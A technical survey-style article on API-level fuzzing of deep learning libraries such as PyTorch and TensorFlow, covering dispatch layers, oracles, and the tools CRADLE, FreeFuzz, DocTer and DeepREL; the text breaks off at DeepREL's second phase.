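# Fuzzing deep learning libraries through their public APIs: inferred relations between calls, and the native-code defects that escape

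## How a deep learning library is layered, and how a fuzzer tests it

A deep learning library is a collection of functions for building, training and running neural networks. The best known are PyTorch and TensorFlow. Programmers mostly call these libraries from Python. The documented functions they call make up a library's public application programming interface (API), and programmers often refer to a single such function as "an API" as well. Python is convenient to write but slow to run, so the libraries do their heavy arithmetic in compiled code, known as native code. It is written in C++ for ordinary processors (CPUs) and in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++, for graphics processors (GPUs). Python manages memory automatically, but C++ largely leaves this to the programmer, so a mistake in native code can read or overwrite memory unrelated to the calculation.

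Fuzzing is one way to find such mistakes. A fuzzer is a program that generates many inputs, runs the software on each and checks for wrong behaviour. Since 2022 researchers have built fuzzers that test deep learning libraries one function at a time, which is called API-level fuzzing. One of them, DeepREL, infers which functions in a library should behave alike and then compares their behaviour. These fuzzers have found many defects in native code and missed others. Which defects they miss depends on the path a call takes through the library and on how the fuzzer recognises a fault.

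### From a Python call to a kernel

Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces one PyTorch call, `torch.logaddexp(x, y)`, from top to bottom. The function takes two tensors (arrays of numbers) and computes log(eˣ + eʸ) for each pair of corresponding elements. More than 20 C++ function calls can lie between a Python call like this one and the code that does the arithmetic.

The call enters C++ through a binding, a generated function that links the Python name to the native code. The binding checks the arguments' types and converts the Python objects into their C++ counterparts. PyTorch's developers list the native operations in `native_functions.yaml`. Orenstein (2026) explains in *How Does the Dispatcher Work?* that the build system uses this file to generate both the Python bindings and the table that connects each operation to its kernels. A kernel is the native function that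 carries out one operation on one kind of device.

The dispatcher then selects the kernel. Every tensor carries a set of labels called dispatch keys, such as CPU, CUDA and Autograd. The dispatcher takes the keys of the tensors in the call, adds any that the current context has enabled, removes any that the context has excluded, and runs the code for the highest-ranking key that remains. During training, that key may well be Autograd, whose code records what PyTorch will need to compute gradients. This code also excludes the Autograd key and dispatches the call again. The dispatcher then chooses the kernel by device, using the CUDA kernel for tensors in GPU memory and the CPU kernel for tensors in main memory.

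Inside the CPU kernel for `logaddexp`, the code branches again by data type, with separate branches for low-precision, complex and ordinary floating-point numbers. The branch for ordinary numbers has two versions of the arithmetic, one for single elements and one that processes several at once. The kernel avoids the textbook formula, log(e^a + e^b), because a number like e^1000 is too large for the machine to represent. It computes the equivalent m + log(1 + e^(−|a−b|)) instead, where m is the larger of the two elements a and b. For 1000 and 999 this gives about 1000.31, where the textbook formula would give infinity. A single documented function can therefore be implemented by many separate pieces of native code, and a test on one device with one data type runs only some of them.

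TensorFlow has much the same structure. A developer registers an operation with the names and types of its inputs, then registers kernels for it, each for a specific device and, if needed, a specific data type. The example in TensorFlow's *Create an op* has four kernel registrations, covering 32-bit floating-point numbers and 32-bit integers on both CPU and GPU. TensorFlow generates a default Python wrapper from the operation's registration.

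The documented functions are built on these generated bindings. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a work on fuzzing kernels directly, notes that some of these functions prepare the arguments or add their own checks, while others add little beyond documentation. It also notes that only some native operations have bindings. The check for a given rule may therefore be in the Python function, the binding or the kernel, or it may be missing from all three through an oversight.

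### Tensors and the rules an input must meet

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties of a tensor. The data type determines how the machine stores each number and how precisely. The number of dimensions is the number of axes, such as one for a list or two for a table. The shape gives the size along each axis, and the elements are the values themselves. A tensor of shape (3, 4, 5) has three dimensions and 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 elements.

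Most functions accept only some tensors. For example, TensorFlow's `Conv2D`, which slides a small filter across a batch of images, requires an image tensor with four dimensions and one of six data types. The filter must also have four dimensions, and the size of its third must equal the size of the image tensor's last, which is the number of colour channels or their equivalent. The strides argument must hold exactly four numbers, and the first and last must be 1. A valid input is one that meets all of a function's rules on type, shape and value.

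A fuzzer that picks inputs at random will rarely satisfy the rules just listed. Suppose it picks each tensor's number of dimensions from 0 to 4, its data type from 20 options, and its sizes and strides from 1 to 15. Even if it always gives the two tensors the same data type and always supplies four strides, only about one attempt in 280,000 satisfies the rules.

Python is dynamically typed, so a function's definition need not state what kind of argument it takes, and the interpreter determines the type only when the call runs. Christou and colleagues point out that earlier tools that worked from Python therefore needed an expert to write down the rules for valid arguments, or to write helper code for each function. The native declaration of `logaddexp`, by contrast, states that it takes two tensors and returns one, but the C++ type "Tensor" covers every shape and data type. The remaining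 rules are in the documentation, in checks scattered through the code, or not written down.

### Exceptions and crashes

A library should reject invalid inputs. In an example TensorFlow gives developers, a kernel that accepts only vectors first checks the shape of its input and returns an "invalid argument" error if the check fails. In Python, the error appears as an exception, so the calling program can catch it and continue. PyTorch's `torch.gcd`, which computes greatest common divisors, also raises an error for numbers that are not integers. Such exceptions are intended behavior, but an exception on a valid input may be a bug.

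A crash ends the whole process, including the Python interpreter, and an ordinary Python error handler cannot catch it. Crashes in native code mostly take one of three forms. In a segmentation fault, the operating system stops a program that has accessed memory it is not allowed to use. A "floating point exception" is, despite its name, usually an integer division by zero, and it is not a Python exception. In an abort, the program stops itself, typically because of a failed assertion, which is an internal check of a condition that developers believe always holds, such as that an axis number is smaller than the number of axes. A failed assertion may prevent an illegal memory access, but it still ends the process, and a fuzzer rightly counts it as a crash because the library should have rejected the input earlier.

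How much this matters depends on who supplies the input. A researcher who crashes their own script loses a little time, but a service that passes strangers' data to a kernel can go down or leak data from its memory. PyTorch's *Security Policy* warns that outsiders can use inputs to attack a system, and advises users to validate those inputs and keep the library up to date. For example, NVD's *CVE-2026-65918* (2026), published in July 2026 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a defect, since fixed, in torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images. A damaged or malicious GIF file could make the decoder read past the end of its data, which might crash the program or disclose neighbouring memory.

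In another case, neither of two layers sufficiently checked an input. vLLM, a program that serves large language models, let users send prompts already encoded as tensors. PyTorch 2.8.0 had turned off its integrity checks by default for sparse tensors, which store only some elements together with their positions, and vLLM did not check them sufficiently either. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, a malformed tensor could then cause a PyTorch operation to write outside its memory, crash the server and possibly let an attacker run code there. The developers patched vLLM in version 0.11.1, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*, this fix only disabled tensor prompts by default. Versions before 0.13.0 still lacked the check when an operator enabled them.

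### How a fuzzer generates inputs

The word "fuzz" dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that produced streams of random characters. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing more generally as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond the program's expected inputs. Many fuzzers start from seeds, which are usually well-formed inputs, and mutate them, for example by changing a value, lengthening a list or flipping a byte.

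Only an input that breaks a rule can expose a missing check, so a fuzzer needs some invalid inputs. But if nearly all inputs are invalid, the calls stop at the first type check and the kernels hardly run. The best inputs for finding missing checks tend to be valid in every respect but one.

General-purpose fuzzers produce raw bytes, and a small program called a harness turns these into arguments and makes the call. Qin and colleagues give an example for `torch.fmod`, which computes remainders. The first byte of the input selects the data type. Its value is 19, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 12, and number 7 in the harness's list of 12 types is 32-bit floating point. The second byte, 10, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the tensor has 2 dimensions. Two groups of four bytes give the shape, (3, 4), after division by 16, and the next 48 bytes supply the 12 elements.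 If the fuzzer changes the second byte from 10 to 11, the tensor gains a third dimension, and the harness reads all the elements from a different place. Changing one byte can thus produce a quite different tensor that the library can still accept.

Many fuzzers also use coverage to decide which inputs to keep. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzing engine, records which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches a new branch (one outcome of a decision in the code), libFuzzer keeps it and mutates it to try to reach more code. Coverage is also used to measure results, and there the word has two easily confused meanings. Code coverage is the share of lines or branches that the tests have executed, while API coverage is the share of the library's functions that they have called. A tool could reach 100 percent API coverage by calling every documented function once, yet leave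 most branches in the kernels unexecuted.

### How a fuzzer recognises a fault

A fuzzer's oracle is the rule it uses to decide that an outcome is wrong. The simplest oracle reports any crash. It adds almost no overhead, because the operating system already detects crashes, and it works without knowing what the function should return. But it misses many defects. As Manès and colleagues explain, a faulty write may replace a pointer (a stored memory address) with another valid address, and the program may then finish with a wrong result. Or the damage may cause a crash only later, when unrelated code requests memory, so the crash appears to come from the wrong function.

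Sanitizers close part of this gap. A sanitizer adds checks to a program when it is compiled and reports illegal operations as the program runs, even those that would not have caused a crash. AddressSanitizer, the usual choice for memory errors, keeps a record of which addresses are valid and checks it before each access. It detects reads and writes outside an object and uses of memory that the program has already released, but far from every unsafe access. According to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the program typically runs at half its normal speed and has to be specially compiled. The standard PyTorch package does not include these checks.

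Neither method detects a kernel that stays within its memory but computes the wrong number. Finding such a silent error, which causes neither a crash nor an exception, requires some idea of the right answer. Differential testing obtains one by giving the same input to two implementations and treating disagreement as a sign of a bug. The CPU and GPU kernels for one operation are a natural pair to compare. They seldom agree to the last digit, because rounding depends on the order of the additions, so the tester has to allow some difference. Qin and colleagues set a relative tolerance of 10⁻² and an absolute one of 10⁻³, so for a result near 100, a discrepancy of almost 1 is not reported. Differential testing also misses any mistake that both kernels share, whatever the tolerance.

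### Three ways a defect escapes

A fuzzer that works through the public API finds a defect in native code only if a call reaches the faulty code, the call's input triggers the fault, and an oracle checks for that kind of fault. An invented function, `pick_row(table, i)`, which returns row number i of a table, will show how each condition can fail.

Suppose that the library also contains a kernel of `pick_row` for compressed tables that never checks i, and that no documented function leads to it. The fuzzer will never execute the faulty line, whatever inputs it generates. The defect may still matter to someone who calls the native code from C++, or after a later release adds a Python function for compressed tables. A check in the Python layer can also hide a defect, by stopping every bad input before it reaches a kernel that lacks the check. TensorFlow does part of its checking only in Python,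 so a crash that Qin and colleagues caused from C++ might be impossible for a Python user to reproduce. They reported only the crashes that they could reproduce from Python.

In a second invented defect, the ordinary kernel finds the start of a row by multiplying i by the number of columns, and stores the product in a 32-bit integer. If the product exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits, the kernel reads from the wrong place. A fuzzer that limits each dimension to 15, as the `fmod` harness does, never builds a table of more than 225 elements. The faulty line runs thousands of times and the coverage report includes it, but every result is correct because no table is large enough to trigger the defect. The limit exists because a table of two billion 32-bit numbers takes up about 8 gigabytes and would slow every test, but any such limit excludes some defects.

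Finally, suppose the fuzzer tries a value of i one past the last row, and the kernel accepts it and returns whatever numbers lie in memory after the table. That memory usually belongs to the same process, so the operating system does not stop the read, and Python receives a row of plausible numbers. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes records a success. AddressSanitizer would probably report the illegal read. A comparison with the GPU kernel would expose the fault only if that kernel rejected the value or returned different numbers.

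## 2019 to early 2022: from whole models to single calls

### Comparing whole networks

Before researchers tested single functions, they tested deep learning libraries by running entire neural networks. A network is a series of layers, each of which calls a library function on a tensor, using weights (numbers set during training), and passes the result to the next layer. When a network that labels pictures gets one wrong, the error does not prove that the library has a bug, because an imperfect network will mislabel some pictures even when it is implemented correctly.

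In *CRADLE* (2019), Pham, Lutellier and colleagues avoided this problem by applying differential testing to whole networks, running the same trained network on different libraries. They used Keras, a high-level library that at the time let users choose TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK or Theano as the backend, the lower-level library that did the arithmetic. They collected 30 trained models and ran them through 15 versions of Keras.

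To tell real disagreements from rounding, CRADLE scores each backend's output. For networks that label pictures, the score is 2^(5 − r) if the correct label is in position r among the backend's top five predictions, and 0 if it is not among them. The distance between two backends is the difference between their scores. For a picture of a petri dish, TensorFlow ranked the correct label first and scored 16, while CNTK ranked "analog clock" first and scored 0 because "petri dish" was not in its top five. With the settings Pham and colleagues chose, a distance of 8 on a single picture was enough for CRADLE to flag the two backends.

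The cause was a mistake in batch normalization, a step that rescales values according to how widely they vary. The correct formula divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The CNTK version divided by √(variance) + ε. If ε is 0.001 and the variance is 1, the two divisors are about 1.0005 and 1.001, a difference too small to notice. If the variance is one millionth, they are about 0.032 and 0.002, and the result is some 16 times too large. Even an error this large can be hidden in overall accuracy figures. One network for recognising dog breeds ranked the correct breed first for 29.9 percent of pictures on both TensorFlow and CNTK, although the bug made the two backends disagree about individual pictures.

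CRADLE also helps locate the fault. It records the output of every layer on both backends and looks for a layer whose outputs differ much more than its inputs did. In a run with 781 function calls, this pointed to batch normalization.

Pham and colleagues found 12 bugs, of which 7 gave wrong results and 5 caused crashes. Developers had fixed 9 of them by the time of publication. The three wrong-result bugs that the paper describes in detail were all in the code that connects Keras to a backend, not in a native kernel, and the two published fixes are changes to Python code. This is not very surprising, since popular trained networks call common functions with ordinary settings, and their users would already have encountered many of the bugs that such calls trigger.

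### Changing the networks

Two tools from 2020, Audee and LEMON, altered existing networks to get beyond ordinary settings. *Audee* (Guo, Xie and colleagues) started with seven networks and randomly changed the settings of their layers. If that exposed nothing, it changed the inputs and weights with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising variants, combines them and adds random noise. It looked for crashes, disagreements between four libraries, and "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns for undefined results such as the square root of a negative number.

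Audee found 26 previously unknown bugs: 13 crashes, 8 NaN errors and 5 disagreements between libraries. Developers had confirmed or fixed 7 of them when the paper appeared. Audee counted a disagreement only when two libraries produced different labels, so a kernel could return wrong numbers without being reported if the final label stayed the same. Guo and colleagues also had to list by hand the possible settings for every function they wanted to vary, which they did for 25 functions.

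LEMON also changed the network's structure, for example by inserting or removing layers. *DevMuT* (2025), a work on testing with whole models, says that LEMON chose its mutations by random search and then compared the mutated networks across libraries, as CRADLE had done.

These tools reached few functions. *Free Lunch for Testing* (2022), which introduced the API-level fuzzer FreeFuzz, counted those they called in TensorFlow 1.14. CRADLE's models called 59. LEMON's starting models called 30, and its mutations raised the number to only 35.

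The main obstacle was that a layer inserted by LEMON must have the same output shape as input shape, or the rest of the network may no longer fit. Suppose a tensor of shape (32, 28, 28, 16), a batch of 32 images with 16 channels each, passes between two layers. LEMON can insert a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, since this keeps the shape the same, but it cannot insert a pooling layer that halves the height and width. A later layer may have weights for 28 × 28 × 16 = 12,544 numbers per image, and it would now receive 3,136. LEMON can insert a convolution only if its stride, padding and number of filters preserve the shape. The rule excludes many functions and restricts the others to a few combinations of arguments.

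Code coverage was low too. *COMET* (2022), which describes another tool that generates models, reported that the latest technique at the time covered only 16 percent of the branches in TensorFlow's modules for building and running models.

Some researchers continued to test libraries with whole networks. *Muffin* (2022) built new networks from scratch so that it could test training as well as finished models, and argued that testing single layers is inadequate. Some faults do appear only when several functions interact, and a fuzzer that makes one call at a time cannot find them. But most of a library's functions had never been in any of these test networks, and calling them individually was a much more direct way to reach their kernels.

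### FreeFuzz: starting from calls that work

In a network, each layer receives its input from the layer before, but a function called on its own needs a valid input from somewhere else. FreeFuzz takes inputs from three kinds of existing code: example snippets in the library's documentation, the developers' own tests, and 202 public neural network models. It wraps the library's Python functions in recording code and runs all three. For each call, it stores the type and value of every argument and the shapes of the tensors.

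Suppose a snippet applies a convolution with 16 input channels, 33 output channels, a filter of width 3 and a stride of 2 to a tensor of shape (20, 16, 50, 100). FreeFuzz records four integers and one tensor. Python's type for the tensor would be just "tensor", which is too vague to be much use, so FreeFuzz uses a finer description, called a FuzzType, that includes the number of dimensions and the data type. Here the FuzzType would be a four-dimensional tensor of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

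To generate a test, FreeFuzz picks one recorded call and a random number of its arguments to change. For each argument, it randomly decides whether to change the type, then either generates a new value or takes one from its database of recorded calls.

| Argument | Change of type | Random new value | Value from the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Another number of dimensions or another data type | A random shape or random elements | A shape or elements from another recorded call |
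| Number, Boolean or string | Another of these types | A random value of the same type | A recorded value for an argument with the same name and type |
| Tuple or list | The same rules, applied to each element | A random value for each element | A recorded tuple or list |

The database helps most with arguments that accept only a few values. A convolution's padding mode, for example, might be the string "reflect", which a random generator would almost never produce. If a snippet uses "reflect" in a two-dimensional convolution, FreeFuzz can try the same string in the three-dimensional version. It is more likely to borrow values from functions whose definitions resemble that of the function under test.

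FreeFuzz has three oracles. The simplest looks for crashes and failed internal assertions, and ignores exceptions that plainly reject an invalid argument. The second, differential testing, compares the results of the same call on the CPU, on the GPU with cuDNN (Nvidia's library of neural network routines), and on the GPU without it. The third compares speed at different precisions. A 16-bit number contains less information than a 32-bit one, so a call on 16-bit tensors should not take longer than the same call on 32-bit tensors. If it does, FreeFuzz reports a possible performance bug. This rule has exceptions, since some processors have to convert 16-bit numbers before they can calculate with them. FreeFuzz relies on the other two oracles to find memory errors.

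The FreeFuzz paper reports usable records for 1,158 of 2,530 functions (630 in PyTorch and 1,900 in TensorFlow), or about 46 percent. The tool found 49 bugs. Developers confirmed 38 as previously unknown and had fixed 21 by the time of the paper.

This was a large advance on the 35 functions that LEMON reached, and it needed no hand-written settings. But a recorded call does not show which features of the input made it valid. In the convolution above, the size of the tensor's second dimension and the number of input channels are both 16 because they have to match. FreeFuzz records both values but not the link between them. If it changes the number of channels to 24 and leaves the tensor unchanged, the library rejects the call. Many of the inputs FreeFuzz generates fail this way.

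### DocTer: reading the rules in the documentation

DocTer, which starts from the rules, began as a University of Waterloo thesis, Li's *Documentation-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning API Functions* (2020). Xie, Li and colleagues developed it into a larger system in *DocTer* (2021) and presented it at ISSTA, a software testing conference, in July 2022. The system covers the deep learning libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch and MXNet.

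The documentation for TensorFlow 2.1.0 alone ran to 2,334 pages, too many for people to read through by hand after every update. But developers tend to phrase similar rules in the same few ways. DocTer learns these phrasings from a sample and searches the rest of the documentation for them.

It first replaces particulars with general labels. The words "float32" and "int64" both become D_TYPE, "tensor" and "list" become D_STRUCTURE, and whole numbers become CONSTANT_NUM. A parser then turns each sentence into a tree that shows which words depend on which. Xie and colleagues selected 30 percent of the parameters at random, 3,086 in all, and marked by hand which kinds of rule each description contained. This took 36 hours. For every fragment t of a tree and every kind of rule a, DocTer then calculates

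P(a | t) = (number of descriptions that contain t and state a) / (number of descriptions that contain t).

If a fragment is common enough and this probability is high enough, DocTer adopts the pair as an extraction rule. The required probability was 0.9 for TensorFlow and MXNet and 0.7 for PyTorch. When several fragments predict the same thing, DocTer keeps the smallest because it matches the most sentences.

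For example, the documentation of the TensorFlow function `tf.nn.atrous_conv2d`, a convolution whose filter has gaps between its elements, describes the parameter `value` as a "4-D Tensor of type float". After the replacement, this becomes "CONSTANT_NUM d D_STRUCTURE of type D_TYPE". The fragment "of type D_TYPE" occurs often in the sample, and every description that contains it states a data type, so its probability is 1.0. The remaining words match rules for the kind of structure and the number of dimensions. DocTer then restores the original words and obtains three constraints: `value` must be a tensor, have four dimensions and contain floating-point numbers.

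DocTer might generate a conforming input from these constraints, such as a tensor of shape (2, 7, 7, 3) filled with random floating-point numbers. For a violating input, it picks one parameter at random and breaks one or more of its constraints, for instance by giving `value` three dimensions, while the other arguments still conform. It also tries boundary cases, such as an empty list or a tensor with one dimension of size zero, like (2, 0, 7, 3). If one parameter's description refers to another, as in "must have the same type as x", DocTer generates x first.

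An error in `tf.nn.max_pool3d`, which developers have since fixed, shows why this helps. The function divides a tensor into blocks of size `ksize` and returns the largest value in each. DocTer supplied a tensor with the required five dimensions and one of the two permitted padding strings, and set `ksize` to zero. Neither the documentation nor the code forbade zero, so TensorFlow divided by it and crashed. A purely random generator would hardly ever have found this error, because the function rejects any other padding string before it reaches the division.

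In another bug, listed in the National Vulnerability Database as CVE-2020-15265, `tf.quantization.quantize_and_dequantize` accepted an axis number larger than the number of axes in the tensor, which caused a segmentation fault. Here too, a call could reach the code that lacked the check only if its other arguments were all valid.

### How well DocTer worked

DocTer extracted 16,035 constraints for 2,415 functions. To check them, Xie and colleagues annotated another 603 parameters by hand. Of the extracted constraints, 85.4 percent were correct (the precision), and DocTer found 78.2 percent of the constraints stated (the recall). Without the probability threshold, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 81.6 to 27.9 percent.

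DocTer did worst on rules about permitted values, such as a requirement that a number be between 0 and 1, and found only 55.9 percent of them. Sentences stating these rules were less common in the annotated sample, so some phrasings were too rare to pass DocTer's thresholds. This weakness matters for finding memory errors, because an illegal access often depends on a value such as an index or an axis number.

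For the fuzzing experiment, DocTer generated 1,000 inputs per function that satisfied the constraints and 1,000 that violated them. Its only oracle was a crash in native code. A baseline program generated 2,000 inputs per function without the constraints, although it had information about which arguments should be tensors.

DocTer found 94 bugs, while the baseline found 59. Of the 94, 63 were new, and developers fixed 49 of these and confirmed another 5. The difference does not seem to be due to chance, since over eight repetitions DocTer crashed 172.0 functions on average and the baseline 115.6. Conforming inputs revealed 75 of DocTer's bugs and violating inputs revealed 81, with many revealed by both. Of the 75 bugs from conforming inputs, 18 were found by accident, through inputs that were actually invalid because DocTer had extracted a wrong or incomplete rule.

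It is less clear how many of these bugs were in native code. The paper gives the language of 37 fixes. Seven changed both Python and C++, 19 changed only one of the two, and 11 changed only the other. The 19 were in C++ according to one passage, but totals later in the paper fit only if they were in Python. The language of a fix is also a rough guide at best to where the bug was, because developers can fix a missing kernel check in either language.

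Xie and colleagues also wrote the baseline themselves. Outside comparisons came later. Christou and colleagues compared DocTer with IvySyn, and *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (2023) tested both DocTer and FreeFuzz on known bugs.

Only 33.4 percent of the inputs that followed every rule DocTer had found ran without an error, compared with 21.5 percent of the baseline's inputs. Two thirds of the calls meant to exercise a function's main code therefore failed. Xie and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to incomplete documentation.

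### What recorded calls and documentation leave out

FreeFuzz can test only functions that its snippets, tests or models call. According to the FreeFuzz paper, this left 1,372 functions, more than half, without any recorded input. These are probably the less popular functions, where users have also had fewer chances to notice faults.

The exact share depends on what one counts as a function. Libraries contain older names for the same function, methods attached to tensors, and low-level operations that few people call directly, and a count can include or exclude each of these. *Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference* (2022), the paper on DeepREL, uses a larger total than FreeFuzz's 2,530, so its percentages are not comparable with those in the FreeFuzz paper. The number of functions tested is safer to compare, though it also depends on how one treats duplicates.

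DocTer needs a usable description of a function, though not an existing call to it. Before the experiment, Xie and colleagues excluded 2,666 functions. Slightly more than half were deprecated, meaning that the developers advise against using them, and others had no arguments or no section on parameters. *Deep Learning Library Testing*, a 2024 survey, also reports that many less common functions lack documentation detailed enough to yield constraints. Rules too complicated for DocTer to represent, such as those about lists inside lists, applied to 6.4 percent of the sampled parameters.

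Both tools handle undocumented rules poorly. If two sizes must match but the documentation omits this rule, DocTer will usually generate sizes that differ. FreeFuzz starts with matching sizes, but its mutations soon make them differ. The library then raises an exception before the kernel runs, so the fuzzer misses any defect there, even though the API coverage figures include the function.

The remaining gap is in the oracles. DocTer reports only crashes, so it misses every silent error. FreeFuzz can detect some silent errors by comparing CPU and GPU results, a method that later tools kept, but the comparison can raise false alarms. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) used it too, and developers rejected one of its reports because the difference came from rounding in the separate numerical libraries that the two devices use.

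FreeFuzz's comparison also misses faults that both devices share, a drawback of the move to single calls. CRADLE compared libraries written by different teams, which are unlikely to contain the same mistake. The CPU and GPU versions of one function come from the same project. They often have the same Python code above them, and their authors may have worked from the same formula. In the batch normalization error, for example, the misplaced ε was in connecting code that ran before any kernel on either device. CNTK would have produced the same wrong answer on a CPU and a GPU, so FreeFuzz's comparison would have missed the error.

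## July 2022: how DeepREL infers that two calls are related

FreeFuzz could test a function only if it had recorded an existing call to it, and its comparison of CPU and GPU results missed any error that was the same on both. Yinlin Deng, Chenyuan Yang and two colleagues, at the University of Illinois and Stanford University, addressed both problems with DeepREL, which they released in July 2022 and presented that November at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference. In *Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference*, they hypothesize that a library contains many functions with similar inputs and outputs. If two functions are alike, a fuzzer can call one with an input recorded for the other. It can also compare how the two behave on the same input, since their behavior should match.

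For example, PyTorch's `torch.vsplit` cuts a tensor into pieces along its first dimension, and `torch.tensor_split` does the same along any dimension. A recorded call to `vsplit` contains everything a fuzzer needs to call `tensor_split`, even if no snippet, test or model has called `tensor_split` before. The two calls should also return the same pieces.

MeMo, a tool from 2021, finds equivalent functions in Java projects by extracting relations from their documentation. But the documentation of deep learning libraries seldom gives these relations in a form that a program can use. When Deng and colleagues substituted MeMo for their own inference, it found only 28 relations in PyTorch and 17 in TensorFlow. DeepREL therefore guesses which functions are related and runs them to test the guesses. It has four phases: it selects pairs of similar functions, works out how to call one with the other's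 arguments, checks whether the two agree on recorded inputs, and fuzzes the pairs that pass.

### Value equivalence and status equivalence

DeepREL starts from a function with a recorded input, called the source (S), and lends that input to another function, called the target (T). Two relations can hold between them, and both are relative to a finite set of inputs, D. The source and target are value equivalent on D if they return the same result for every input in it:

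S ≡ T (mod D) ⟺ S(x) = T(x) for every x in D

Here "mod D" means that the relation holds on the inputs in D but may not hold on others. One pair of related functions is `torch.broadcast_shapes` and `torch.broadcast_tensors`. The first computes the common shape to which several tensors can be stretched. For the shapes (3, 1) and (1, 4), it returns (3, 4). The second stretches the tensors themselves, so a program can get the same answer by creating empty tensors of those shapes, stretching them and reading the shape of one. The two methods use different code, so a disagreement would reveal a fault in one of them.

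Many functions have no counterpart that returns the same result, so DeepREL also uses a weaker relation. It gives each call one of three statuses. Success means that the call finished normally, Exception that it raised a known error, and Crash that it failed in an unexpected way, such as a segmentation fault or a failed internal assertion. If ⟦S(x)⟧ stands for the status of S on input x, the source and target are status equivalent on D when

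S ~ T (mod D) ⟺ ⟦S(x)⟧ = ⟦T(x)⟧ for every x in D

PyTorch's `AdaptiveAvgPool3d` and `AdaptiveMaxPool3d` both reduce blocks of a tensor to single numbers. For a block containing 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the maximum is 6, so the two are not value equivalent. But they should accept and reject the same tensors and output sizes.

Two functions are semantically equivalent if they give the same result on every possible input. The three relations form a chain:

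semantic equivalence ⟹ value equivalence on D ⟹ status equivalence on D

Neither arrow works in reverse. The pooling functions are a counterexample for the second arrow. For the first, a counterexample is `torch.abs`, which removes minus signs, and `torch.relu`, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the tensors in D contain no negative numbers, both functions return them unchanged, so they are value equivalent on D. But given −3, `torch.abs` returns 3 and `torch.relu` returns 0. D could easily lack negative numbers in practice. The tensor in the DeepREL paper's worked example comes from `torch.rand`, which generates only numbers from 0 up to 1.

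Value equivalence on D is evidence of semantic equivalence, but not proof. DeepREL uses at most 100 inputs for D, while a single tensor of shape (2, 2, 4) with 32-bit elements has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible values. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend choosing representative inputs that both functions accept.

Two functions that are equivalent on every input may still be useless for finding wrong results, because they may run the same code. Li, Li and colleagues make this criticism of DeepREL in *Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries* (2024). Their example is `tf.math.is_non_decreasing`, which checks that no number in a tensor is smaller than the one before it. It wrongly returned True for the numbers 10 and 9, stored as unsigned 32-bit integers, because it subtracted each number from the next and checked that no difference was negative. Unsigned integers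 cannot be negative, so 9 − 10 wrapped around to 4,294,967,295. DeepREL paired this function with `tf.compat.v1.is_non_decreasing`, a version kept for older programs, which gave the same wrong answer. TensorFlow's developers have since replaced the subtraction with a direct comparison. DeepREL can still use inputs from one function in such a pair to test the other, but comparing their results will not reveal errors in the code they share.

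### Phase 1: finding candidates in the documentation

DeepREL's list contains 1,592 PyTorch functions and 6,381 TensorFlow functions. Trying each function as a source with every other function in its library as the target would mean about 2.5 million pairs in PyTorch and 40.7 million in TensorFlow. DeepREL uses the documentation to select the most promising ones. It takes two things from each function's page: the signature, which consists of the function's name and its arguments' names in order, and a one-sentence description. It turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

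cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

For signatures, DeepREL splits the names into words and reduces each word to its stem. The vector for a function has one entry for every word in the vocabulary:

weight of a word = (its occurrences in this signature) / (its occurrences in all signatures)

Deng and colleagues call this TF-IDF, the name of a common weighting method in search engines, although the standard formula includes a logarithm. Suppose "torch" occurs 1,600 times across all the signatures and "sections" 8 times. In a signature that contains each word once, "torch" has a weight of about 0.0006 and "sections" a weight of 0.125, 200 times as much. The cosine multiplies matching weights, so a shared "sections" contributes 40,000 times as much as a shared "torch". This helps DeepREL pair `vsplit`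 with `tensor_split`, which both have an argument called `indices_or_sections`.

The same weighting can also give related functions a low similarity score. Deng and colleagues give `tf.maximum(x, y)` and `tf.minimum(x, y)` as an example of very similar signatures. But if "maximum" and "minimum" occur 20 times each, "x" 1,000 times and "y" 400 times, the formula gives a similarity of only about 0.003, because the rare words that differ far outweigh the common ones that match. The low score matters less because DeepREL ranks candidates instead of requiring a fixed score, and it also compares descriptions.

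For the descriptions it uses Sentence-BERT, a neural network that turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings have a high cosine. The description of `vsplit` says that it splits its input into multiple tensors vertically, while that of `tensor_split` says that it splits a tensor into multiple sub-tensors. A match of this kind does not depend on the functions' names. DeepREL then takes the larger of the two cosines:

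similarity(S, T) = max(signature similarity, description similarity)

One strong resemblance is therefore enough for a high score. An average would give a lower score to two functions with different names but nearly identical descriptions. However, some unrelated functions also get a high score, and DeepREL has to eliminate them later by running them.

For each function, DeepREL keeps the 10 most similar others, which leaves at most 15,920 pairs in PyTorch and 63,810 in TensorFlow. Deng and colleagues also tried keeping 5, 15 and 20. With 5, DeepREL reached far fewer functions. With 15 or 20, it reached about as many as with 10 but gave more false alarms, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number kept. With 10, a full run of all four phases took 12.8 hours for PyTorch and 26.3 hours for TensorFlow. A fixed number may suit TensorFlow less well, because 2,579 of its functions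 exist only for compatibility between versions, and near-copies of a function can take up several of its ten places.

### Phase 2: turning one call into another

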